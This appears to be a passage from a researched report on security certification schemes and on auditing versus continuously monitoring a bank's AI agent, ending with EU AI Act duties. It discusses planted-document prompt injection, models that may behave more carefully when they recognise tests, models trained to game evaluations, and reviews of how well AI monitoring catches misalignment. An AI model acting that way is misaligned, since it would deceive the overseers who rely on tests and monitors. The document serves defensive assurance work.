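|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6, not approved by the council | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3, not approved by the council | 7 | 25 |

Some of these failures were technical. None of the scanners noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. Others were failures to enforce the rules. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required the researchers to close it. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that scanning companies enforce the rules loosely because a strict company may lose customers to a lenient one. Their experiment cannot show whether this motive or carelessness was the cause, and six scanners are a small sample of the 97 companies approved at the time.

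The researchers then ran 17 gentle tests on 1,203 real shopping and payment sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation serious enough to fail the standard. They could not confirm that most of these sites had passed a scan, but assumed they had because banks require it. The most common violation, loading program code from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered it, was one of the less urgent ones and appeared on 63 per cent of the sites. Only 14 per cent sent sensitive information without encryption, and 5 per cent exposed a database to the internet. The study therefore does not show that a thief could easily rob 86 per cent of the sites.

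The questionnaires were even harder to check. The most detailed version for shops had 340 questions, and an outside scanner could automatically verify the answers to only 31. Unless a shop also had an audit, banks had to take its word for most of the rest. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty in the United States for answering untruthfully, although a card company might fine a shop after a breach.

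Compliance also did not rule out a large breach. The American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 even though it had been marked compliant. One case cannot show whether compliant shops have fewer breaches than others, but it shows that a customer can infer little about any one shop from its compliance.

PCI SSC shared the paper with the companies that test scanners for approval, and told the researchers that it regularly warned or removed scanner vendors after complaints. It also said that it kept changing its approval tests so that vendors could not tailor their scanners to pass them.

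The standard has changed since then. PCI SSC's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* gave 31 March 2025 as the date when a group of new requirements would take effect. Two of them concern the security of payment pages, including the kind of outside code that Rahaman and colleagues found on so many sites. But according to PCI SSC's *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025), the council dropped both from the questionnaire for merchants that keep no card data on their own systems. These merchants instead confirm that their site "is not susceptible to attacks from scripts". This is simpler for a small shop, but much harder for an outsider to check than a specific measure.

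### A checklist for small firms

The UK launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a list of basic measures in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malicious software. DSIT, the department responsible for the scheme, describes two levels. At the basic level, a firm answers questions about its own security and an outside body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the firm's systems. A certificate lasts one year.

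The best evidence is on whether the measures work once a firm has them in place. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019), the first evaluation of the scheme's effectiveness, found that they worked well against the attacks they were meant to stop, in which someone exploits a weakness over the internet with widely available tools. This is useful because these attacks require little skill and small firms often have no security staff. The finding does not cover skilled attackers who write new tools for one target.

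*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) analysed 45 incident reports, some involving ransomware, from a company that manages security for others, to see how far the Cyber Essentials measures could have prevented the breaches. Using real incidents keeps the analysis close to what attackers do, but an attack that a firewall blocks on the first attempt may never lead to an incident report, so a collection of breaches leaves out many of a checklist's successes.

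Both studies are about the security measures themselves, not certification. A certified firm could still have missed an update on a computer that nobody sampled, or have stopped installing updates a month after it passed.

The UK government evaluated its own Cyber Essentials scheme in 2023 and published the research on the scheme's tenth anniversary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* (2024). The main findings, according to the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, are that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, improves their understanding of risk and encourages them to take further steps, and that buyers use it when choosing suppliers. Most of these findings concern what organisations know and do, which is easier to measure than the number of attacks that certification prevented.

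### Did the certificate make the difference?

If an insurer finds that certified firms make far fewer claims than others, the checklist may have protected them. But careful firms may also be more likely to get certified, and they might have made few claims anyway.

This effect can be large. In a hypothetical market, careful firms have two incidents a year per 100 firms, careless firms have ten, and certification changes nothing. If 80 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 20 per cent of the others are, certified firms will have 3.6 incidents a year per 100 firms and the others 8.4. An advertisement could truthfully report that certified firms have 57 per cent fewer incidents, even though certification prevented none.

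Edelman's data showed the opposite selection, with untrustworthy sites more eager to get the seal. Which kind of firm applies probably depends on how hard the certificate is to get and how valuable it is. A scheme that demands substantial work may put off careless firms, while a badge that is easy to get and trusted by customers may attract them. Comparing certified with uncertified firms can therefore make a scheme look better or worse than it is.

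The UK's NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80 per cent after a large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus. Because the company asked the whole network, the result depends much less on which businesses would have volunteered. But the company may also have given its partners new software or training, and without a similar network that did not certify, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the scheme. The NCSC also promotes Cyber Essentials, so it has reason to choose a successful example.

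*Mind the security gap* (Cooper, 2023) examined organisations that were compromised while they held Cyber Essentials certification. Such cases can reveal a missing security measure or a poor check, but they cannot show whether certification reduces risk. That requires comparing breach rates among certified and uncertified firms.

Compulsory certification offers a better comparison. Cooper notes that in 2014 the UK made Cyber Essentials mandatory for certain central government contracts. A researcher could follow suppliers before and after they had to certify, and compare them with similar firms whose contracts did not require it. The certified group would then include both careful and careless firms. An AI scheme could improve on this by randomly choosing which applicants to certify first, since a new scheme is likely to have a waiting list anyway.

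### Scoring risk at the State Department

The US State Department was an early user of continuous monitoring. From 2008 its iPost system collected security data from computers at its offices and embassies and converted it into risk scores. By 2011 it covered more than 100,000 systems and gave every administrator a prioritised list of repairs each day, according to SANS Institute's announcement of an award for the programme, *U.S. Department of State Office of the CIO Wins 2011 National Cybersecurity* (2011). Administrators could see each day which missing update mattered most, instead of reading about it in an audit the following year.

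The announcement credits iPost with "drastic risk reductions". However, a lower score shows only that staff have fixed problems the score includes. If an embassy's score covers its Windows computers but not the routers that connect them to the internet, staff can bring the score close to zero while an attacker can still enter through a router that nobody has updated for years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the State Department's iPost system in *Information Security* (2011). iPost covered only Windows machines and left out some types of security control, and the department had not documented how it ranked risks, as Route Fifty's *State at odds with GAO over its pioneering security system* (2011) reported. The weight given to each risk matters because administrators will work on whatever earns the most points. If a missing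 update counts ten times as much as a weak password, they will leave the weak passwords until last, and an outsider could not judge whether this made sense without knowing the reasons for the weights.

The department used automated tools and collection schedules to keep iPost up to date, but GAO also found that some data were late, inconsistent or incomplete, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *GAO, State Clash Over Infosec Documentation*. A computer that stops reporting can look problem-free unless the system treats missing data as a warning. The bank's nightly test should also treat missing results as a warning, because a crashed test records no unauthorised payments.

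The department accepted some recommendations but denied that iPost gave an incomplete picture of threats. Its chief financial officer, James Millette, called securing every area "impossible and impracticable" and said the aim was security that suited the department's own threats, according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). He had a point, since a tool that finds problems on 100,000 computers is useful even if it misses the routers. But to justify its criticism, GAO only had to show that managers who relied on the score might overlook what it left out. The department could have answered much of this criticism by listing beside every score the devices and controls it covered.

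GAO also wanted iPost to name the person responsible for monitoring each site and repairing its flaws, but the State Department refused. ETSI has since taken a similar approach to GAO's, requiring a named person for each system. Without one, everyone who sees a daily score may expect someone else to act on it, which leaves the score of little use.

iPost is good evidence that an organisation can monitor a very large network every day and give staff practical instructions. The evidence that it reduced successful attacks is much weaker. That would require a count of break-ins as well as scores, ideally with a comparison between offices that began using the system at different times.

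### FedRAMP's move to automated evidence

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US government agencies, now applies a similar idea to outside companies. It already required what it called continuous monitoring, but its director, Pete Waterman, considered this little more than an annual assessment with periodic check-ins, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

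The newer approach, FedRAMP 20x, requires a provider to meet a set of Key Security Indicators and to use software to check as many of them as possible. For example, a provider might run a program that lists every administrator account without a second login step, rather than describe its login policy in a long document. In the first pilot, an independent assessor still validated each provider's approach.

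FedRAMP's 20x pilot began in April 2025 and attracted 26 cloud providers. FedRAMP's former authorisation board had processed fewer services than that in its last four years (FedRAMP, 2025). Software could produce the evidence quickly, but people still had to decide whether it was good enough. The *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff completed reviews of only 13 submissions because of the unexpected demand.

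A second phase ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and admitted companies that had passed the first, along with certain other services, including AI products that FedRAMP had prioritised. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, granted the first authorisations on 6 March and had approved six more providers by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). It concluded that providers could build the automated checks into their existing tools and that the indicators were easy to adapt to higher levels of security, but acknowledged that some had confused participants.

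The approach is no longer only a pilot. Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation* (2026) reported that a third phase began in April and that FedRAMP planned to open general submissions between July and September. Knox Systems (2026), which sells FedRAMP services, counts 56 indicators for services with low security needs and 61 for those with moderate needs. It says companies could adopt the programme's new rules from 4 July 2026 and everyone must follow them from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP is still working on the highest level, and on 9 September it asked for comments on how to develop 20x for Class D, the top of its new four-letter scale.

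In July, FedRAMP also added a public status, "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)", to its online marketplace, along with a clear sign when a provider has a plan to correct its problems. This improves on the website seals that vanished, because government buyers can see that a service has a problem and that the provider is working on it. Attackers can see this too. The label should be fairly safe if it gives no details of the flaw, but it still shows them which services to examine.

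FedRAMP's pilots have so far shown that companies can supply automated evidence and that officials can use it to make decisions. They have not shown whether the new approach makes cloud services safer. To find out, FedRAMP would need to compare how long faults go unnoticed, or how often breaches occur, under the old and new approaches. The services in the pilots are too few and too recent for a reliable comparison of breaches. Assessors could compare detection times sooner by planting harmless mistakes in test systems and recording how long each approach takes to find them.

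### Which findings apply to AI systems?

Most of these findings apply directly to the servers, staff accounts and databases around an AI agent, because an attacker can exploit an open database whether or not a language model uses it. The bank could use Cyber Essentials for its office computers and automated checks like FedRAMP's for its hosting platform, but neither would test whether the agent follows an instruction it reads on a help page.

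The lessons about incentives apply to AI certifiers, which also depend on fees from the companies they assess, but the strength of the effect may differ. TRUSTe's seal was aimed at people who saw it for a few seconds while registering, whereas many buyers of AI agents are businesses that can request the full report and employ someone to read it. The finding that TRUSTe's sites were twice as likely to be untrustworthy therefore may not hold for certified AI agents.

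Missed flaws are likely to be at least as serious a problem for AI. SQL injection was an old and well-understood attack by 2014, yet half the tested scanners missed a simple example. An instruction planted for a language model can be worded in almost any way, in any language, so a fixed list of test phrases will probably miss more. The bank should judge a testing company by how many previously unseen attacks it finds in an agent with known weaknesses, much as Rahaman and colleagues judged the card scanners.

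Just as a website can show scanners a harmless page, a dishonest AI company could send the assessor's requests to a safer model than the one its customers use. Assessors can make this harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times, although a model that recognises tests might still behave more carefully during them.

The good results for Cyber Essentials are harder to apply to AI. An update can close a known hole in ordinary software, and an assessor can confirm that it is installed. No update makes a language model immune to planted instructions, so the results apply best to limits that ordinary software enforces, such as the refund restriction. A yes-or-no checklist item for whether the model resists prompt injection would hide how much the test results vary.

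Risk scores have a similar problem. iPost could count missing updates on a Windows computer, and two careful people would get the same number. If they tested an AI agent, they might choose different attacks and get failure rates of 0.2 and 2 per cent for the same system. The State Department's administrators could also see a score fall as they installed each update, but after changing a system prompt, the bank may need thousands of new test attacks to tell whether the agent has improved.

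AI assessors have an easier job in one respect, because they can test a copy of the system. Rahaman and colleagues had to use gentle tests on real shops because heavier ones could have disrupted sales, and the card council told them that this limit makes some flaws difficult to test for from outside. The bank can attack the test copy of its agent thousands of times without affecting customers. The results will be useful only if the copy has the same model, prompt, documents and permissions as the live agent, so the bank would have to check that they match before every run.

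## Can continuous assessment replace the one-off audit?

The bank's next outside audit is due in March 2027. Its software now attacks a copy of the agent 400 times every night, and the finance director wants to know why the bank should pay for an audit as well. The case for cancelling it has four steps:

1. A deployed AI system changes.
2. The evidence from an assessment covers only the system that the assessor examined.
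3. An old audit therefore does not support claims about the system as it is today.
4. So continuous assessment should take the audit's place.

### What the Australian regulator found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has officially backed the first three steps. In late 2025 it reviewed AI use at selected large firms, and on 30 April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry with its conclusions. APRA (2026) found that firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based checks, which it called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous monitoring that would catch drift or a failed control promptly.

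The letter also helps explain why firms miss changes. APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification, so a firm might not learn that its supplier had changed the model. Controls on software changes were also under strain because AI tools now help staff write code much faster.

APRA's findings are good evidence of what large Australian firms do, but the letter does not report how many lacked monitoring and gives no example of a loss resulting from an outdated audit. Its description of models that "learn" and "adapt" fits some systems better than others. The model behind the bank's agent, for example, does not learn from customers' messages and stays the same until the vendor replaces it, although what customers ask may change gradually.

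The third step is too strong. If an auditor read the payment tool's code in March and the code is identical in December, the findings about that code still hold, and software can confirm the match in seconds. But the attack tests were run on the old model, so their results may not hold for the new one. An old audit supports a claim about today's system only if somebody has checked that the parts the claim depends on haven't changed.

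APRA did not take the fourth step. It expects firms to assess risk and security comprehensively before deployment and throughout a system's life, and to monitor the system continuously in proportion to how critical it is. APRA said in its media release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but warned in its letter of stronger supervision and possible enforcement against firms that manage AI risks badly. An Australian bank that cancelled its audit would have to find another way to check matters that a nightly attack test does not cover, such as the vendor's contract and what staff would do if the agent failed.

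### Who checks the monitor?

Step four follows only if continuous assessment can do everything the audit did. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with APRA about old audits but denies that monitoring can replace audits. He argues that a monitor is itself software that people have configured to draw conclusions about other software, and that nobody knows whether to trust those conclusions until somebody evaluates the monitor. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem. It applies equally to a language model that grades another model's answers.

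Suppose the bank's test program counts unauthorised payments by searching the dummy payment tool's log for the word "paid". In June an engineer updates the tool, and its log now uses the word "completed" instead. The program then finds no payments, so the agent passes every night even if it makes unauthorised ones. Running the same test more often would not reveal the error.

Brown points out that ETSI's method for continuous assessment requires people to approve the measurements before the automated loop starts. He regards this approval as itself a point-in-time audit. He therefore proposes a stack with the AI system at the top, the monitor in the middle and a periodic review by an independent professional at the bottom. At the bank, the reviewer could question the 0.5 per cent threshold or ask why the nightly test ignores the tool that changes customers' contact details, neither of which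 the test can do itself.

Brown founded and runs BABL AI, which sells independent audits of AI systems, so he stands to gain if companies decide that every monitor needs an independent audit. His central point still holds, but some of the claims he bases on it are weaker.

Auditors make mistakes too. If a monitor has to be checked before its results can be trusted, the same seems to apply to the auditor who checks it. Brown ends the chain of checks with a qualified professional's judgement, but approved scanning companies certified Rahaman and colleagues' test shop while it still had major flaws. A better reason for the review is that an independent reviewer is likely to have different blind spots. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a serious error in the bank's test and a reviewer would find 70 per cent of such errors, the chance of an undetected error would fall to 6 per cent. The benefit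 would be smaller if the reviewer relied on the same list of attacks as the bank's engineers.

The bank can also automate part of the check on the monitor. It could keep a deliberately weak copy of the agent, one that makes any payment a document contains instructions for, and run the same test on it every night. If the weak copy passes, the test is broken. This would have exposed the "paid" and "completed" mistake on the first night. So not all of the evaluation has to happen "on a particular day", as Brown maintains. But somebody still has to choose which weaknesses to build in, and a copy that makes improper payments would not reveal that the test doesn't cover phone numbers.

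The bank's internal audit department could have found the mistake in the log, so the bootstrapping problem also doesn't show that the reviewer must come from outside. The argument for an outside reviewer is about incentives, because the managers who set the threshold also want the agent to pass. Brown himself writes that a monitoring tool "ideally" needs an independent layer.

Brown expects a review of the monitor to take weeks and to be needed less often than tests of the AI system, partly because the monitor changes less. That is plausible for a program that checks whether a disk is encrypted. An attack test changes more often because its developers have to keep adding new attacks. Brown gives no costs or worked examples.

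A lack of skills could prevent firms from replacing one-off audits with continuous assessment. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. A firm that cannot evaluate an agent once is unlikely to design software that can do it every night. It could buy the software, but would then need to know whether anyone had tested it.

The bank could reasonably drop the part of the March audit that repeats the nightly test. If that test works, an auditor who spends a week planting the same kinds of instructions will learn little that the bank does not already know. That week would be better spent trying to break the test. The bank would still need an audit, though it might be a smaller one.

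### What practitioners struggle with

Rao and colleagues, whose report NIST published in March 2026, give a fuller picture of the practical obstacles. They sorted the material from their workshops and 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring, each of which the bank would need for its agent:

| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the agent quote the correct fees? |
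| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Does the document search respond in time? |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and useful to people | Do customers understand what they are approving? |
| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system | Do planted documents cause payments? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Does the bank delete chat logs on time? |
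| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wide effects on people's lives | Do older customers lose access to help? |

The nightly test covers only part of the security row. A bank that cancelled its audit because of that test might stop checking the other five rows altogether.

Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary, but they ran into the same obstacles whatever they were trying to monitor.

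One difficulty was a lack of trusted standards. Participants said they had nothing to judge their monitoring against, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. This is Brown's bootstrapping problem from a buyer's point of view.

Poor visibility was another, because the companies that develop, host and use a model each see only part of what happens. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. The bank also lacks access, because the vendor controls the data.

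Monitoring can also invade privacy. To watch live conversations, the bank's software has to process what customers write about their debts and salaries. Removing names may not be enough to protect them, since the time and details of an action can identify a person. The nightly test avoids this problem by using invented customers, but it can't show what real customers or attackers are doing. An auditor who reads 200 conversations once a year would intrude on far fewer people.

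Cost is a further barrier, especially for agents that carry out long tasks or need human reviewers. To use invented prices, if each of the bank's test attempts cost 10 cents, 400 a night would cost 14,600 euros a year. An engineer who spent an hour every morning on the results, at 60 euros an hour, would add 21,900 euros. Staff time can easily cost more than computing.

Participants also found it hard to hire and train qualified staff. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with blind spots and overconfidence.

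Annual audits also need standards, access to the model and skilled staff, so these difficulties are not a case for choosing them over monitoring. Privacy and running costs are bigger problems for continuous monitoring, because it handles more data and never stops.

### Tuning the agent to the test

Workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start targeting it. The bank's engineers see a score every morning and will try to improve it.

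Engineers could improve an agent's test score without making the agent any safer. Suppose they write 20 versions of the system prompt, and with every version the agent makes an unauthorised payment in response to 1 per cent of planted documents. They test each version on a fresh set of 400 documents and keep the one with the best score. Each version has about a 9 per cent chance of producing no more than one payment, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is about 85 per cent. The engineers would then probably report, without cheating, a failure rate of 0.25 per cent or lower for an agent that still fails 1 per cent of the time.

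Model developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game those tests. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, but was writing in a personal capacity.

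Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. The bank can count payments exactly, but conversations in which the agent misled somebody about a loan are much harder to count. Misleading customers may therefore never get a threshold, however much it matters to them.

The usual remedy for tuning to the test is to keep some of the test secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that companies should not view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant recognisable data in the tests to detect later whether a company has trained a model on them. They also recommend setting the measures and success criteria before anyone sees the results.

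An auditor could keep 4,000 documents that the bank's engineers have never seen and test the agent on them every quarter. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would make about 40 payments in each test, and one that had really reached 0.25 per cent would make about ten, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Staff can also tune for an annual audit, because they know the date in advance and can prepare for it. Continuous tests make it harder for them to behave well for only one week a year, but also give engineers far more feedback they can use to learn the test. The secret documents would help with both problems, provided the auditor replaced them before the engineers worked out what they contained.

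### When nobody acts on the alarm

A monitor protects customers only if somebody responds to what it detects. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when a system detected an anomaly. APRA noticed a related problem in security teams, which were using AI to find weaknesses but struggled to fix them as quickly.

False alarms make people slower to respond. If the nightly test gave 29 false alarms and two real ones a year, 94 per cent of its alarms would be false, and staff might well dismiss the real ones too.

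The best answer is to decide on the response before the first alarm and let software take the first step. For example, if the nightly test records three or more unauthorised payments, the software could switch off payments to new accounts until a named engineer has read the conversations. This would stop a real attack before anyone came to work, though a false alarm would delay some customers' payments for a morning. The bank would need staff who could make urgent payments by hand, which fits APRA's demand for credible fallback arrangements wherever critical operations depend on AI.

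An outside auditor can check whether engineers act on the alarms that continuous assessment raises. The software can record how quickly engineers close each alarm, but an engineer can close one without reading it. The auditor could pick ten closed alarms and ask to see what the engineer found and changed. People also ignore audit reports, so the auditor should also check whether the organization acted on last year's findings.

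### Matching the check to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for combining audits with monitoring. They wrote it for the companies that build the most capable AI models, so it applies to the bank's vendor more directly than to the bank. The 48 authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organisations that evaluate or certify AI and might get more work if companies adopted the plan. Each author does not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

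They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, including management, safety culture and incident plans, in depth once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour, settings and patterns of use.

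The bank could divide its own work in the same way. The March audit would cover who approves changes and how staff respond to incidents. The new model and the new tool in September would each have prompted a review. Every night, the software would test the agent on the planted documents and compare its settings with the approved ones.

In the most useful part of the plan, Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and the safety settings. If a condition no longer holds, the finding lapses or drops to a lower status until an auditor has reviewed it. Here is how the bank's March report might look in December if the auditor had written it this way:

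| Finding in March 2026 | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed none of 300 planted instructions | Same model, system prompt and tools | Lapsed when the vendor replaced the model |
| The agent cannot change customers' contact details | No new tools | Lapsed when the bank connected the second tool |
| The payment tool logs every payment | Same code in the payment tool | Valid, because software compares the code every night |
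| Two people approve each change to the system prompt | Same procedure, checked within the past 12 months | Valid until March 2027 |
| A weakness in the hosting platform would take a skilled team weeks to exploit | No large improvement in attackers' tools | No longer reliable |

A reader could see at once which parts of the audit still apply. The bank would not have to repeat the whole audit after every change, and it could not use the whole report to reassure customers about a model the auditor never saw.

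The finding about the hosting platform is the difficult one, because comparing settings would not detect that attackers have better tools. Brundage and colleagues also allow for findings with a time limit. A short limit would suit this case, so the bank might let any estimate of an attacker's effort expire after three months.

The conditions are also hard to set. If any edit to the system prompt cancelled the attack test results, a bank that made 100 edits a year would lose them every three or four days. If only "major" changes counted, the bank could call almost anything minor. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how large a change must be, and advise auditors not to overreact. But they warn that a seemingly modest change, such as a looser filter, can greatly increase the risk. The bank and its auditor could agree beforehand on which changes require a new attack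 test. For example, any edit to how the agent treats retrieved documents would require one, but a new greeting would not.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of confidence. An auditor who tests a model for three weeks and believes what the staff say may miss problems that another auditor would find by spending a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give very rough estimates of what each would cost.

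| Level | Typical work | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with deeper access, staff interviews and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
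| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access and extensive automated monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

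The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The 2027 dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments beginning soon.

In this scheme, continuous monitoring makes an audit deeper and more expensive, the reverse of what the finance director hoped for. An AAL-2 auditor does only a little monitoring, mainly to confirm that customers are using the model the auditor tested. AAL-3 involves extensive monitoring, with certificates that automatically lose their status after a material change.

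The bank can manage some of these things now because it has full access to its own prompts, tools and logs, but it cannot see inside the vendor's model. It could ask the vendor for an AAL-2 audit and look closely at the check that the tested and deployed models match, which would help with unannounced updates. Even after a good result, the bank would have to test its own agent.

### METR's judgement of Anthropic's models

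A review that METR published on 20 October 2026 is an example of careful outside judgement. It examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI company assessed the catastrophic risks of its own models. The report's section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm from several kinds of misalignment. The safeguards include automated monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff and systems use the models.

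In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

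They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. This is a real case of what Brown describes, in which outsiders looked at a monitor and trusted it less afterwards. However, they judged the monitoring from a document and did not test it, so the case shows why a review is useful but not how weak the monitoring was.

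Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas AAL-1 also requires the auditor to test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long anyone can rely on its agreement. If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion does not apply to a more capable model. It might have applied if it had rested on strong safeguards, provided they stayed in place and still worked on the new model.

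METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up its own development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so the extra access may not explain why the second contained a more specific warning.

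Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a related report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing that evidence was. Anthropic has also said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This could become a form of continuous assessment by people, who can notice things no one thought to measure. However, Mother Jones points out that such access still depends on company policy, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine anything and would not be paid by the company.

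The bank's auditor could present its judgement in the same form as METR's. It might conclude that the risk of an unauthorised payment was low on 16 March 2027, mainly because the bank had switched off payments to new accounts, and that it could not confirm that the agent resists planted instructions. If a product manager switched those payments back on in May, readers of the report would know that its conclusion no longer applied, even if the nightly score had not changed.

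## What do laws and regulators require after deployment?

If the product manager switched those payments back on in May, the auditor's conclusion would lapse, but nobody would have a legal duty to check the agent again unless a law imposed one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, combines a check before release with duties that last as long as the system is in use. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, and most of those rules do not apply yet.

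### Which systems, and from when

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. An agent that answers questions about accounts and makes payments is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the bank also used it to help decide who gets a loan.

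The bank could not avoid the rules by putting the credit score in a separate tool. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat connected AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Having an employee approve each loan would not exempt the bank either. This example assumes that the bank's agent is high-risk.

After the postponement in July, the duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another postponement.

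The articles on conformity assessment and monitoring have formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties. However, these articles have little to apply to until the definition of high-risk systems takes effect.

If a high-risk system is in service before the starting date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The bank's changes in September 2026 would be too early to count. If it left the agent's design alone after 2 December 2027, it could keep running the agent without ever doing the assessment. This gives companies a reason to put off improvements. But vendors retire old models, so the bank would probably have to replace its model within a few years,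 and that could well be a significant change.

Some duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, customers have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The vendor has had duties as the provider of a general-purpose model since August 2025. If its model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, those duties include adversarial testing, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against attack. The testing covers the vendor's model, so it could miss a weakness in the bank's prompt or payment tool.

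### The check before release

The provider is responsible for most of the work. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the provider of its agent even though it only buys access to the model.

For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex VI*, the bank would check that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and that the technical documentation shows the agent meets the requirements. It would also check that its design process and monitoring match the documentation, then sign a declaration of conformity.

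Outside assessors ("notified bodies" in the Act) have a role only for the biometric systems on this list, such as those that identify people by their faces. A bank could therefore lawfully release a high-risk agent that no independent tester had attacked. The self-assessment has no expiry date, whereas a notified body's certificate for a listed system lasts at most four years.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider also needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control particular attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has the same five headings.

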